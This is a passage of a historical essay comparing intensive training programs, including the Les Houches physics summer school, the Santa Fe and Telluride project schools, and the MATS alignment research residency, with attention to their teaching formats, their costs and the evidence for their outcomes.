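Alan Turing, who never took the course, had completed a detailed design for a computer called ACE at Britain's National Physical Laboratory by the end of 1945, much influenced by the American plans. He was not a typical reader of those plans, since he had described the principle behind stored programs in a mathematical paper in 1936. But his laboratory had no electronics staff and was still looking for engineers in the summer of 1946. It did not have a working machine until 1950.

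Other readers had trouble with the ideas. Von Neumann drew his circuits in a notation for idealized nerve cells. Calvin Mooers, who worked on the Naval Ordnance Laboratory's computer, recalled that von Neumann used this notation in 1945 to explain computer design to Mooers's group. They were not ready for it, because neither the language nor the concepts came from electronics. For engineers like these, lectures on adders and delay lines by the people who had built ENIAC were probably much more useful than another copy of the draft. By August 1946, Mooers had learned enough to lecture in the course himself.

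The lectures were slow to appear in print because the staff recorded them on a wire recorder that often broke down, and some lecturers took a long time to produce a manuscript or never did. The first two volumes came out in late 1947 and the last two on June 30, 1948. Until then, most of what the lecturers had said could reach other laboratories only through people who had attended. By the time the last volumes appeared, the Manchester machine was already running and Wilkes had been building EDSAC for more than a year. The fourth volume, which covered the complete designs, had the largest gaps, with no record of six of its fifteen lectures. The 1985 edition filled some of the gaps using notes taken by a student, Frank Verzuh.

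## The physics summer schools at Les Houches, Varenna and Cargèse

Physics students in postwar France could read about modern quantum theory, but few people nearby could explain it. French universities barely taught the theory, which physicists elsewhere had been using since the 1920s. From 1951, a summer school at Les Houches, in the French Alps, brought foreign physicists to France to teach it. Verschueren's (2019) history of the school, *Cécile Morette and the Les Houches summer school for theoretical physics*, is based largely on the school's archives and its founder's papers, so it can be used to check some of the stories that alumni and directors tell about the school.

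### Cécile Morette's plan

Cécile Morette was 28 when the school opened. She had studied in Paris and then worked in Dublin, Copenhagen and, from 1948, at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. In Europhysics News' *Les Houches Summer School*, she later described the difficulties facing French graduates who wanted to do research. Only experts could understand the original papers, and beginners had trouble finding anyone to guide them. If they heard of a laboratory doing important work, they did not know how to approach it. Morette avoided these problems because the physicist Frédéric Joliot helped her get to Dublin, where leading theorists were willing to take on a complete novice.

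Morette modeled her school on the summer schools in theoretical physics that the University of Michigan ran from 1928 to 1941, where Enrico Fermi often lectured. *The Summer of 1954 and Paths to the Institut Laue-Langevin* (Worcester, Faraone and Zaccai, 2017) traces her idea to Freeman Dyson, who arrived in Princeton in the same month as she did. Dyson had just attended a revived Michigan school, where Julian Schwinger lectured on his approach to quantum electrodynamics, the quantum theory of light and electrons. He had also spent part of that summer traveling with Richard Feynman and learning Feynman's very different approach. That autumn he showed his colleagues in Princeton that the two approaches were equivalent. Morette could see from his example how much a young physicist might gain from a few weeks with the right people.

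She committed herself to the plan after the American physicist Bryce DeWitt proposed marriage. Verschueren argues that very few people in her position could have carried it out. He points to her French upper-middle-class upbringing, which had taught her to deal confidently with powerful men, and to the Allied bombing of Caen in 1944, which killed her mother, sister and grandmother. The slide on the school's creation in Peyla's *L'Ecole de Physique des Houches* (2025) names Joliot, the Nobel laureate Louis de Broglie and the senior education official Pierre Donzelot, among others.

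Finding a building took longer. Morette wrote to a company that ran mountain hotels in June 1950 and to the head of a school in Briançon in February 1951, presumably to ask about premises. She eventually borrowed some farm buildings from the architect Albert Laprade, a friend's father. The University of Grenoble's council created the school on April 18, 1951, and the first students arrived about three months later. *The School High in the Alps* (Europhysics News, 1999) describes one hut, too small to hold a car, that slept two and had running water but no heating.

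### Mornings, afternoons and the examination

Verschueren reports 200 applicants for 35 places in the first year. Bryce DeWitt, who attended that session, wrote in Physics Today (1951) that the class had about 25 students from eleven countries. The two figures may differ because some people came for only part of the summer. The next few classes had about 30 students, half of them French, according to *Third Summer Session at Les Houches* (Physics Today, 1953) and Glauber's *Theoretical Physics in the Alps* (1954). The organizers mainly wanted young researchers who could not get equivalent teaching in their own countries, and scholarships covered nearly 80% of the cost. Professors earned 80,000 francs a month in 1951, or about $230, so the pay is unlikely to have attracted many of them.

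Students had two lectures between 9:30 and 12:30, six days a week for eight weeks. That made 96 lectures, twice as many as the Moore School gave in the same time. The three longest series in 1951 covered quantum mechanics, quantum field theory and low-energy nuclear physics. Each began with the foundations and quickly reached the level a student needed to start independent research.

The afternoons were for discussion, often outdoors in the mountains. Students organized study groups, and visiting physicists gave seminars. Wolfgang Pauli, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, helped plan the programs so that they dealt with real problems in physics. Lectures were optional, but nearly everyone attended. At weekends the whole school went climbing. Roy Glauber, who taught there in 1954, recalled in *An Excursion with Enrico Fermi, 14 July 1954* (2002) that people worked hard and enjoyed the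 scenery only in brief intervals between lectures, so the afternoons were probably less leisurely than they sound.

For the examination at Les Houches, each student chose one question out of four and had two days to answer it, using any help available, before defending the answer in an oral. French students were used to competitive examinations that they sat alone, from memory. Here they had to judge which problem they could solve and work out whom to ask about the parts they could not, as a theorist does in research. The oral made it risky to hand in someone else's argument without understanding it.

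Joaquin Luttinger, who taught quantum mechanics in 1952, thought the students learned a great deal from one another. In Physics Today's *A Report from Les Houches*, he wrote that nothing helped a talented but isolated student more than being put among better-trained ones, because pride then did more than any instructor could. He also valued the contacts, because he thought theoretical physicists relied so heavily on conversation that anyone who waited for the journals would fall behind. But he did not think an eight-week summer school could replace years of daily contact with research, so he hoped the school would encourage universities to set up year-round centers.

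### What one student took back to Saclay

Bernard Jacrot came in 1954, soon after he began research with neutrons at Saclay, the French atomic research center near Paris. His group needed theory to interpret its experiments. Léon van Hove, one of the lecturers, brought the manuscripts of two papers that later changed how physicists interpreted such data.

In a neutron-scattering experiment, a beam of neutrons hits a sample, and the experimenter measures how much momentum and energy each neutron exchanges with it. Before van Hove, interpreting the results usually meant assuming a particular model of the sample and calculating what it would do to the beam. He showed that the pattern depends on a single function, *G*(*r*, *t*). Roughly speaking, if an atom is at some point now, *G* gives the average density of atoms at a displacement *r* from that point after a time *t*. The scattering is then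 proportional to

*S*(*q*, *ω*) = (1 ÷ 2π) ∬ *G*(*r*, *t*) e^(i(*q*·*r* − *ωt*)) d*r* d*t*

where *q* and *ω* stand for the momentum and energy that the neutron gives up, each divided by the reduced Planck constant. If the atoms never moved, *G* would not change with time, and the integral would be zero except at *ω* = 0, so no neutron would gain or lose energy. Any energy exchange therefore carries information about motion, whether the sample is a crystal or a liquid. Van Hove's second paper applied the same reasoning to magnets, with the directions of the atoms' magnetic moments in place of their positions. This mattered at Saclay, where the group was especially interested in magnetism. Other researchers had just published dramatic measurements on iron near the temperature at which it loses its magnetism, and nobody found them easy to explain.

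Jacrot later stressed how important it was that the Saclay group had met van Hove that summer. His colleague Albert Messiah wrote that van Hove's course "exactly fitted Jacrot's needs". Whether the course was about neutrons is less certain. The school's brochure advertised it simply as quantum mechanics, and Glauber called it "advanced approaches to quantum mechanics" in his report. Worcester and colleagues think Glauber's phrase describes the new papers well, but admit that it is hard to establish how much neutron physics was taught that year. Van Hove's contact with the Saclay group is well documented. Pierre-Gilles de Gennes, who had been a student at Les Houches in 1953, joined Saclay in 1955 and thanked van Hove for his advice in his thesis on magnetic neutron scattering.

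Jacrot became the first French director of the Institut Laue-Langevin, the international neutron laboratory in Grenoble. He worked on neutrons both before and after Les Houches, so he did not change fields. At the school he learned a better theory and met a theorist he could consult about it.

Some students also wrote up the lectures. Until the school began publishing its courses as books in 1958, it often relied on typed versions of students' notes. Jacrot and an Indian classmate, Bhalchandra Udgaonkar, wrote up the lectures of the American physicist Robert Marshak. Two other students wrote up Dyson's in French, and an English translation appeared more than fifty years later in a new edition of his Cornell lectures.

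### Why the Nobel counts keep growing

Verschueren counts 93 professors and 346 students at Les Houches between 1951 and 1961. Twenty-one of the professors (23%) were or became Nobel laureates, and three of the students (less than 1%) later became laureates. The record is mainly evidence of Morette's skill in choosing and persuading lecturers. Three future laureates among 346 students is still remarkable, but the school had far more applicants than places and could choose the most promising.

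In 1999 she gave Europhysics News a similar count of her own: 19 of the lecturers from the first seven years later won the prize, and so did three students. Other counts are much larger. Van Tiggelen (2020), in *« École de Physique des Houches » has become EPS Historic Site*, writes that 51 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Fields Medal, a leading prize in mathematics, have taught there. In December 2025, Peyla reported that more than 60 physics laureates had come since 1951.

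The school's list explains most of the difference. École de Physique des Houches' *Nobel Prizes and Fields Medalists*, last updated in October 2023, names 58 Nobel laureates and six Fields medalists. It covers more than seventy years and does not distinguish between students, lecturers and people who came to a short workshop. By the list's dates, nine of the Nobel laureates first came after winning. Steven Chu won in 1997 and came in 1999, and Albert Fert won in 2007 and came in 2012. The total also rises whenever a past visitor wins, as Michel Devoret and John Martinis did in 2025, even if the visit was decades earlier and unrelated to the prize.

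A former student's memories add to the confusion. The CERN Courier obituary *Cécile DeWitt-Morette 1922–2017* (2017), written by someone who had been a student in 1951, credits "many of its students and some teachers" with a Nobel Prize, a Wolf Prize or a Fields Medal. But in the first eleven years, more teachers than students were future or existing Nobel laureates. The writer also remembered the eight-week session as lasting three months.

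De Gennes, who won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1991, called the summer of 1953 at Les Houches "the most important two months of my life". He also said that the school had saved his generation of physicists, according to Éditions de la MSH's *La science autrement* (2025), the publisher's notice for a book about the school. Testimony from a physicist of his standing deserves some weight, but Verschueren also describes a "Les Houches mythology" that Morette deliberately built, and he finds many of the alumni's tributes in a volume the school compiled for its fiftieth anniversary.

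University posts are a better measure than prizes, because a good physicist can get a post without being famous. Verschueren used the education ministry's staff lists to trace the French alumni who were teaching in the country's science faculties by 1963. Even these appointments cannot all be credited to the teaching, because Morette appealed directly to Donzelot, and later to his successor, to secure the careers of students who had impressed her at Les Houches.

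### Catching up or changing fields

Most early students at Les Houches were catching up with their own subject. A French physics graduate who learned quantum field theory there in 1951 became better trained but did not change fields. The few physicists who took the phage course had a harder task, because they had to learn to work with living things.

In 1958 the school dropped its basic courses and gave each summer a single theme, because many European universities by then taught quantum and statistical mechanics well. Cold Spring Harbor later dropped its tumor-virus course for the same reason. The themes included low-temperature physics in 1961, the physics of the Earth's environment in 1962, high-energy astrophysics in 1966 and physical problems in biological systems in 1969. Morette, who now published as Cécile DeWitt, wrote in Europhysics News that experienced physicists had little time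 to study a branch outside their immediate work, although they might be well equipped to use it. She mentioned that some professors had come back as students.

Anatole Abragam was an authority on magnetic resonance, the use of a magnetic field and radio waves or microwaves to study atoms and their nuclei. He founded a magnetism laboratory at France's atomic energy commission in 1955. *Les Houches Summer School* (Physics Today, 1963) lists him as a lecturer on paramagnetic resonance for the 1964 session. In 1965, at the age of 50, he returned to Les Houches as a student to learn particle physics.

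According to Physics Today's *Les Houches 1965* (1964), the organizers planned to teach high-energy theory in a way that would make sense to experimentalists. They also planned problem sessions where participants could practice the calculations, which made the course a little more like a laboratory course.

Abragam did not switch fields, and his laboratory remained a world center for magnetic resonance for decades. His summer as a student shows that a senior scientist could spend eight weeks on an unfamiliar branch of physics and was willing to be a beginner in front of younger people, at a school where he had taught the year before. The subject was also less foreign to him than phages were to a physicist, since he already knew quantum mechanics and the habits of physicists.

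The mathematician Alain Connes first came to the school in 1970, when the theme was mathematical physics. Peyla quotes him as saying that the visit was a turning point and that he began to exist as a mathematician there. He won a Fields Medal in 1982. The school may well have changed the direction of his work, but he remained a mathematician.

The sessions on geophysics and biology were more likely to include scientists changing fields, but totals of prizes and university posts do not show how many physicists switched after attending them.

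### Varenna, Cargèse and the NATO institutes

The Italian Physical Society opened a school at Varenna, on Lake Como, two years after Les Houches. Its first session ran from August 19 to September 12, 1953. While Les Houches taught theory, Varenna began with an experimental subject, the detection of elementary particles, especially those in cosmic rays, according to Physics Today's *Physics Summer School* (1953). The two schools cooperated from the start. Morette gave a welcoming address at the first session, and in 1954 Fermi lectured at Les Houches before going to Varenna. He died that November, and the Varenna school was named after him. Some students attended both schools, including Jacrot, who went to Varenna's 1956 session on magnetism.

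Roman Smoluchowski described the 1957 session, on solid-state physics, in Physics Today. It lasted three weeks and had 25 professors, more than 40 students and 28 "auditors", active researchers with doctorates who came to listen. For the auditors, as for Abragam, the school was a way to keep up or to broaden their knowledge. Everyone could hear five 50-minute lectures a day, three in the morning and two from five to seven in the evening. If the school kept a six-day week, that made 90 lectures, almost as many as Les Houches gave in eight weeks. Smoluchowski noticed some "segregation" between students and professors outside the lecture hall, whereas conversation over meals was part of the attraction of Les Houches.

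Varenna produced written versions of its lectures much faster than the Moore School did. Few speakers had delivered a manuscript in advance, so the organizers assigned three students to take notes for each lecturer and also taped the lectures. Within a few days everyone had a mimeographed copy. The organizers then threatened to publish these versions unaltered, which persuaded the lecturers to finish their own.

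The starting date of the school at Cargèse, on the west coast of Corsica, is less certain. The theoretical physicist Maurice Lévy founded it, and Verschueren dates its first session to July 1958. A set of slides on the history of the Cargèse institute, IESC, puts the first school in 1960, in a villa that two families of nudists had built. The institute's brochure, IESC (2025), also places its founding in the early 1960s. The later date seems somewhat more likely, although the slides and the brochure may both depend on the same recollections. Georges Charpak, an experimental particle physicist who used to camp nearby, pressed for something larger than the villa, and the institute opened a lecture theater and other new buildings in 1975.

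The North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) copied the model on a larger scale. In May 1958, a working group of its Science Committee proposed a program of short, advanced international courses called Advanced Study Institutes, and NATO's council approved it that November. NATO could pay scientists to organize a school instead of running one itself. The program, which Les Houches had inspired, partly funded that school's 1970 session. Western money for science was sensitive in France, where a 1953 pamphlet had attacked an alleged American plan to take control of science. Even so, scientists from Eastern Europe had audited courses at Varenna in 1957.

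The spread of the format is good evidence that physicists and governments liked it. Van Tiggelen quotes former director Jean Zinn-Justin, who called Les Houches "the mother of all modern schools of physics". This is fair for postwar Europe, but Morette took the idea from Michigan. Worcester and colleagues credit her with choosing an isolated place instead of a university.

### The rival school at Nice

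In the autumn of 1953, the chemist Moïse Haïssinsky and several colleagues were planning an international center for physical chemistry in Nice, but the project failed. Their organizing committee met on October 27, and Haïssinsky was still writing letters about the project the following February. Verschueren notes that none of the people involved ever went to Les Houches.

The comparison supports his argument about Morette. By 1953 Les Houches had already shown that a summer school could attract eminent lecturers and more applicants than it could take, and Haïssinsky's group had an attractive Mediterranean city to offer, but these advantages were evidently not enough. Morette had won the support of the ministry, a university and physicists in several countries before she had any students, and this may have been the harder part of the work.

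But the failure at Nice does not establish that Morette's connections made the difference, because the two projects also differed in subject and timing, and chemists may have felt less need for such a school than theoretical physicists did. It also doesn't show how much students gained from Les Houches, since the Nice school never got going and had no students whose careers historians could compare with those of Jacrot or de Gennes. The 165 or so applicants whom Morette could not admit in 1951 would be a much better comparison group.

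## The project schools at Santa Fe and Telluride

Students at Les Houches learned mostly by listening and talking. Participants at two American project schools also do research in mixed teams. The school in Santa Fe, New Mexico, covers complex systems, and the one in Telluride, Colorado, covers brain-like electronics.

### The Complex Systems Summer School

The Santa Fe Institute studies complex systems, such as economies, ecosystems and brains, whose many interacting parts make them hard to predict. Its founding president, George Cowan, thought the traditional disciplines had become so isolated that they were strangling themselves, as Brown, Murray and colleagues (2021) recount in *A breeding pool of ideas*, their study of the institute's summer school.

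The school began in 1988. Gardiner, in *The Santa Fe Institute's Complex Systems Summer School*, calls the June 1997 session the tenth annual, and the Santa Fe Institute's *CSSS Success Stories* lists the social scientist John Miller in the class of 1988. Attendance was 84 in 1997 and 43 in 2015, and the institute now gives a figure of about 50. Most participants are graduate students, but postdocs, professors and people from industry and government also come. Delbrück tested his phage students on exponential functions, but many people arrive in Santa Fe without much quantitative training. The Santa Fe Institute's *Complex Systems Summer School* says that anyone will be able to follow the concepts.

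The core lectures cover nonlinear dynamics, scaling, information theory, evolution and networks, according to the Santa Fe Institute's *2016 complex systems summer school*. Nonlinear dynamics deals with systems in which effects are not proportional to causes. A standard example is a rule for next year's population, with *x* as this year's population divided by the largest possible one and *r* as a growth rate:

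*x*(next year) = *r* × *x* × (1 − *x*)

At *r* = 2.8 the population settles at about 64% of the maximum. At *r* = 3.2 it alternates between about 51% and 80%. At *r* = 4 it never settles, and a small error in the starting value doubles each year on average, so an error of one part in a million makes the forecast useless after about 20 years.

If one person in a network of ten knows the other nine, and those nine don't know one another, the average person has 1.8 contacts. But a disease that spreads along a randomly chosen link reaches someone with five contacts on average, because half of all the link ends belong to the person who knows everyone.

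Participants also learn to build computer simulations such as agent-based models, in which many simulated people or animals follow simple rules and the programmer observes what the whole group does. The same program might represent traders in a market or fish in a shoal, so a physicist and an economist can work on it together before either knows much about the other's subject.

### How the teams form

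Participants at Santa Fe choose their own projects. Some bring a data set from home, and others get an idea from a lecture. In 2019 many projects began in a first-week session where people wrote ideas on a whiteboard and signed up for the ones they liked. Teams most often have four members, and participants usually join more than one. Each team gives a presentation and writes a paper.

Brown and colleagues' study seems to have begun as one of these projects. Its five authors came from five institutions and from fields that included environmental studies, informatics, human origins and psychology, and their data end with the 2019 school. They copied the biographies of 1,024 participants and the descriptions of 363 projects from the school's public wikis. Because the records were messy, they had to drop all of 2011 and were left with 823 people and 322 projects, which they sorted into disciplines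 by hand.

They wanted to know whether people chose teammates like themselves. For each participant, they took the share of teammates in each discipline, squared the shares and added them up. Someone whose four teammates all come from biology scores 1. Someone with two teammates from biology, one from physics and one from economics scores 0.5² + 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.375. They shuffled the participants among the team places 500 times for each year and compared the real scores with the shuffled ones. They did the same for gender, career stage, country and university prestige.

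The teams looked much like random mixtures on those four measures. Discipline mattered slightly more. In seven of the years, people worked with others from their own discipline more than chance would predict. The paper came out in February 2021, about twenty months after the 2019 school, so the work took far longer than the four weeks in Santa Fe.

Brown and colleagues also recorded which subjects the teams chose. The school had similar numbers of participants from the social and behavioral sciences (141) and the physical sciences (136), but teams did 112 projects in the social and behavioral sciences and only 11 in the physical sciences. Those 11 projects had about 50 places, so roughly 86 or more of the physical scientists never worked on one. Brown and colleagues suggest that physicists and mathematicians were applying their methods to problems in the social sciences, where researchers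 already use statistical physics to model crowds and the spread of disease. Another possible reason is that physics problems were too technical for a mixed team.

### Three weeks of hardware in Telluride

Neuromorphic engineering is the design of electronic circuits modeled on nervous systems. The Caltech engineer Carver Mead introduced the term. Many of these circuits communicate as nerve cells do, with brief pulses called spikes. In the simplest common model, an artificial nerve cell has a voltage *v* that rises with its input current *i* and otherwise leaks away:

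*τ* × d*v*/d*t* = −*v* + *R* × *i*

Here *τ* sets how fast the voltage leaks and *R* how strongly the input affects it. When *v* reaches a threshold, the cell sends out a spike and the voltage drops back. Below the threshold it sends nothing, which is one reason engineers hope such chips will use far less power than ordinary computers.

Terrence Sejnowski, Rodney Douglas and Christof Koch, who had co-founded the computational neuroscience course at Woods Hole, organized a two-day meeting in a California mountain condominium in 1993. They moved it to Telluride the following year, according to the workshop's *History of Workshop*. Koch and Sejnowski's *Call for Participation in a Workshop on "Neuromorphic Engineering"*, which announced the 1995 session, confirms that the first Telluride workshop took place in July 1994. The 1995 session lasted two weeks, and by 1997 the organizers had settled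 on three weeks.

Sejnowski, Koch and Douglas's *Workshops on Neuromorphic Engineering* (1997) reports on the logistics of the 1997 session. The staff loaded a van with computers in Pasadena, picked up more in La Jolla and drove them to Colorado, while robots came from Zurich by air. Setting up took nearly five days. The workshop occupied an old schoolhouse, where 23 computers needed so much power that the staff ran heavy extension cords from six other rooms. Participants also brought their own workstations, robots and test instruments.

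The 52 participants came from physics, robotics, computer science, electrical engineering and several branches of neuroscience. The organizers had chosen 35 of them from 59 applicants, and invited some of the teachers directly. Everyone attended two lectures each morning, because the organizers had found that three left too little time for questions. Laboratory sessions and tutorials on chip design filled the afternoons, and groups met again from eight to ten at night. One session on hearing was scheduled to start at 9:30 p.m., with no set end time.

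Much of the project work involved connecting one laboratory's device to another's. Teams attached artificial retinas and cochleas, chips that imitate the eye and the inner ear, to a small wheeled robot called Koala. One group modeled how a locust avoids collisions. The organizers had brought four Koalas, and teams ran both a visual and an auditory system on a single robot. Many laboratories then planned to buy a Koala, which Sejnowski and colleagues expected to bring "a modest degree of standardization" to the field. The phage treaty had done the same for viruses, although Delbrück negotiated that agreement deliberately, while the Koala became popular because people had used it together.

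### One network on many machines

Incompatible equipment was still a problem 26 years later. Researchers who trained a spiking neural network in one program often could not run it in another, or on a chip. A Telluride project addressed this with a shared format, the Neuromorphic Intermediate Representation. The University of California, Santa Cruz, called the project a highlight of the workshop, where two of the university's researchers, Jason Eshraghian and Peng Zhou, led a topic area.

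Connecting seven simulators directly to four kinds of chip would take 7 × 4 = 28 translators. With a common format, each simulator and each kind of chip needs only one, for a total of 11. The format describes each cell by its equation, and the machine determines the steps for computing it.

The order of the steps can determine whether a cell fires. Suppose a cell fires at a voltage of 1 and is at 0.90. In the next step it will lose 5% of its voltage through leakage and gain 0.12 from its input. If the program adds the input before applying the leak, the voltage reaches 1.02 and the cell fires. If it applies the leak first, the voltage reaches 0.975 and the cell does not fire. Two of the simulators checked for a spike before applying the leak, so their cells tended to fire earlier.

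Pedersen, Abreu and colleagues (2023), in *Neuromorphic Intermediate Representation*, tested how accurately networks ran after the translation. A network that recognizes handwritten digits averaged 97.7% accuracy on the systems that could run it, with a range of 95.4% to 98.5%. A second kind of network, which reads Braille and feeds its own output back into itself, was less reliable. One version scored 95.0% in the simulator where the team had trained it, 85.0% on one chip and 48.6% on another. Small timing differences can grow in such a network because its output returns as input. The shared format therefore let researchers move a network between machines, but they still had to check that it worked on the new one.

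The work had 15 authors from universities, companies and government laboratories in Europe, North America and China. Many already worked on neuromorphic systems, and some represented the makers of the chips and simulators involved. They gained collaborators and a tool they could use at their own institutions, without having to change fields.

### A new field or a new collaborator

A physicist who spends a month helping an ecologist analyze a food web, and publishes the result with her, has gained a collaborator but has not switched fields. Their collaboration may be just as useful to science as a switch, but the physicist may have shared a method without learning a new one.

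The Santa Fe Institute's alumni stories include both kinds of case. Miller joined the institute's external faculty a year after his summer there and became a professor at the institute in 2003, while keeping his post in social science at Carnegie Mellon University. Marcio Pie, who attended in 2001, wrote that his team's project had led to several more, including a continuing collaboration with another alumnus, from which he expected two or three papers. He was working in a zoology department at the time, so he seems to have added to his old field rather than left it. After the 2022 school, Annika Tjuka told her department about it in slides called *Back to school* (Tjuka, 2022).

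The institute chose these stories to persuade supervisors to pay for their students, and it cites no survey to support them. It also reports that nearly two dozen of its fewer than 2,000 alumni became postdocs there, which is just over 1% if the total was close to 2,000. Brown and colleagues did not investigate what became of the projects, and they list publication records as a subject for future research.

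Telluride's figures are larger but no easier to interpret. The Telluride workshop has trained more than 2,000 people, by its organizers' count, and alumni have founded companies such as Intan Technologies and Nervana. The organizers also mention more than 200,000 scientific citations, but that total includes citations of their own work and of work unrelated to the workshop. Eminent teachers raise the total, as they raise the count of Nobel laureates at Les Houches. Individual papers are better evidence. *TrueHappiness* (2016), which used IBM's TrueNorth chip to recognize emotion, credits the 2015 workshop with making the work possible.

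The class lists show people staying in touch with the workshop, though they had often already entered the field. Kwabena Boahen, Gert Cauwenberghs and Tobi Delbruck are on the 1994 list in the Telluride workshop's *early history 1994 2005*, and all three taught there in 1997. The organizers that year favored applicants who had shown a practical interest in neuromorphic engineering, could help to teach, or could influence the subject at their own institutions. They also admitted "very promising beginners", but the report doesn't give their number. Such a policy strengthens a young field by connecting the people in it, but leads fewer people to switch fields than a school for outsiders would.

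Better evidence on collaboration comes from the Scialog conferences, where organizers assign researchers to discussion groups before they arrive. Nearly everyone in the small groups was unfamiliar with the others' research. *Catalyzing collaborations* (2021) compared these assignments with the teams that formed later, and found that the assigned meetings helped determine who worked together. Since the participants had not picked their groups, friendship cannot easily explain the pattern. The organizers did mix the groups by discipline and interest, so the assignments were not purely random. The study supports the claim that a few hours of arranged conversation can lead to a collaboration, but it does not show whether anyone changed fields.

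### Shallow projects and scarce posts

Members of a mixed team have to find a question, learn one another's vocabulary and produce a result within a few weeks, while attending lectures. The 2019 school at Santa Fe had 43 projects for 81 people. With about four members per team, the average participant belonged to about two teams at once. Most of this work probably lacked depth.

The organizers' main answer is that a project can continue after the school ends. Santa Fe teams have until early November, four months after they leave, to hand in their reports, and the institute encourages them to keep meeting online. Neuromorphic engineers can also take a project from one workshop to the next. At a sister workshop in Capo Caccia, Sardinia, in 2026, Chiara Bartolozzi told participants that they could start a project there and continue it at Telluride, in Bangalore or in their own laboratories,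 according to CCNW's *Day 1* (2026). This is sensible for people whose employers let them travel and give them the time. Brown and colleagues add that the Santa Fe projects are meant for exploring ideas, whether or not they lead to publications. That is a fair defense of a weak project, but it also means that finishing a project is poor evidence that its members can now do research in a new field.

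A newcomer who wants to stay in complexity science may also not find a job in it. Universities mostly hire and promote by discipline, which Brown and colleagues count among the barriers to interdisciplinary research. The Santa Fe Institute says that many people in the subject work "in relative isolation, from within a disciplinary home base". Its remedy is a network of colleagues elsewhere, which makes it easier to do complexity research from a biology or economics department but creates no new posts. Li Vigni (2025) points out in *Computing complex systems* that most complexity institutes have computers and hardly any laboratory instruments. Alumni can therefore usually continue their research with the equipment already on their desks.

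### The schools in 2025 and 2026

The Santa Fe school still lasted four weeks in 2025, from June 8 to July 4, according to UCSC's *2025 SFI Education programs for graduate students*. In 2026 it ran for about three, from June 9 to July 1. Participants formed teams in the first few days, spent two weeks on lectures and project work, and finished and presented their projects in the last three days. The lecturers included Liz Bradley on nonlinear dynamics and Melanie Mitchell on reasoning in AI systems. People from universities paid $4,500 and those from companies $6,000, including room and meals, according to the Santa Fe Institute's *Study Complex Behaviors Across Systems*. The shorter stay is easier to fit around a job, but it leaves even less time for projects.

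The Telluride workshop remained three weeks long. For 2025, the organizers planned for about 30 students and postdocs and a couple of dozen faculty members, nearly one teacher per beginner (Slaney, 2025, *Call for Telluride Neuromorphic Cognition Engineering Workshop*). One topic that year was how brain-like designs might make large AI models more efficient and better at reasoning. The 2026 session, from June 28 to July 17, took the name Neuromorphic AI Workshop, and its organizers asked what neuroscience can teach AI and how AI can help neuroscience. In *Canadian Neuromorphic Engineering Workshop 2026*, Michael Furlong (2026), who co-led a topic on robot perception and control at Telluride in 2025, announced a new two-week workshop in Waterloo, Ontario, for June 2026.

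## MATS: twelve weeks of mentored alignment research

MATS is a nonprofit research residency in Berkeley, California, and London. Fellows normally spend twelve weeks on one alignment project, without preliminary exercises, under a mentor who already works in the field. Participants in the Santa Fe summer school, by comparison, usually divide a few weeks between lectures and about two team projects. In a guide for applicants, MATS warns that the program may not suit people who mainly want a structured curriculum or tasks with well-defined answers.

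### From one mentor to a hundred

MATS began in the autumn of 2021 as a trial with one mentor, Evan Hubinger. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) wanted more people to work on alignment theory, which it defined as reasoning about the problem from first principles instead of running experiments. It asked teachers of an introductory AI safety course to suggest promising students, interviewed the students, and paid them for ten hours a week over six weeks. They worked through Hubinger's reading list, and each wrote an essay explaining and extending an earlier piece of alignment research. Hubinger used the essays to decide who would go on to two months of research on a problem from his own list. Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, recommended grants of $195,000 for the program.

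Ryan Kidd was one of about five people who reached the research stage, and he now helps run MATS. In *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he says the first cohorts had less direction than later ones. The interview is a friendly source, since the interviewer has donated to MATS and MATS sponsors the podcast, but Kidd is frank about several weaknesses.

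By the winter of 2023–24, MATS had 63 fellows and 20 mentors. MATS's *Summer 2026* lists 120 fellows and 100 mentors for that summer. The research changed too. According to Kidd, more than half in early 2026 was on evaluations, which test what an AI model can or will do, and interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. The category that includes theory had shrunk to about 12%.

MATS used to run two cohorts a year and moved to three in 2026. MATS says the first autumn cohort was two weeks shorter than the summer one, and it announced more generous terms for the following winter.

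| Cohort | Length | Stipend | Computing budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2026 | 12 weeks | $15,000 in total | $12,000 in total |
| Autumn 2026 | 10 weeks | $5,000 a month | $8,000 a month |
| Winter 2027 | 12 weeks | $6,400 a month | Up to $16,000 a month for technical work |

MATS also pays for housing, meals and travel, while the laboratory courses at Woods Hole charge students thousands of dollars. A stipend makes it easier for a scientist with rent to pay to take a summer away from a job.

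### A project and a weekly hour with the mentor

How much choice fellows have over their research question depends on the mentor. In one large group, dozens of researchers from Anthropic and other organizations pitch projects at the start of the summer, and fellows have about a week to try some before stating their preferences. A group that builds tests of defensive cybersecurity assigns the project but lets fellows decide how to carry it out. In agent foundations, a mathematical and philosophical branch of alignment, the mentor and fellow aim to agree on a topic by the second week.

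Fellows traditionally hand in a research plan midway through the program and present their results at a symposium at the end. They can expect at least one hour a week with their mentor, plus messages in between. This is a small part of a forty-hour week, and far less contact than students get at Woods Hole, where instructors are in the laboratory until late at night. Some mentors offer more, and the Alignment Research Center, a small theory group in Berkeley, says two or three hours a week is not uncommon.

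Research managers fill part of the gap by meeting most fellows weekly, helping them plan, and getting stalled projects moving. They may also advise fellows on careers or on submitting a paper. MATS introduced them in the winter of 2022–23, partly to separate support from evaluation, so that fellows could raise problems they would not take to their mentor, whose endorsement affects whether they can stay on after the twelve weeks.

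The computing budget pays for rented processors and commercial AI models. Fellows have to justify what they spend. Kidd says most use much less than $12,000 and hardly anyone runs short, so a lack of money for experiments probably didn't hold projects back.

### Six months more

About three quarters of fellows continue into an extension of 6 to 12 months. MATS bases the decision on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the fellow's research plan and final presentation. For the autumn 2026 cohort, MATS expected more than 80% of fellows to stay on, at $7,680 a month.

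MATS estimates that the extension accounts for about 60% of the time fellows spend in the program. If 75% of fellows stay for another 26 weeks, the average fellow spends 0.75 × 26 = 19.5 weeks in the extension and 12 in the main program, which makes the extension 62% of the total. A typical fellow is therefore in the program for about nine months, several times as long as any of the summer courses.

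Fellows who stay for an extension also publish more. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* reports that, in the four cohorts from the winter of 2023–24 to the summer of 2025, 134 of the 179 alumni who took part in an extension (75%) had at least one publication on record, compared with 69 of the 116 (59%) who left after the main program. The extra months probably helped, since three months is a short time to finish a paper. But MATS had also picked the extension fellows for the quality of their work, so they might have published more anyway.

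### Who applied and who got in

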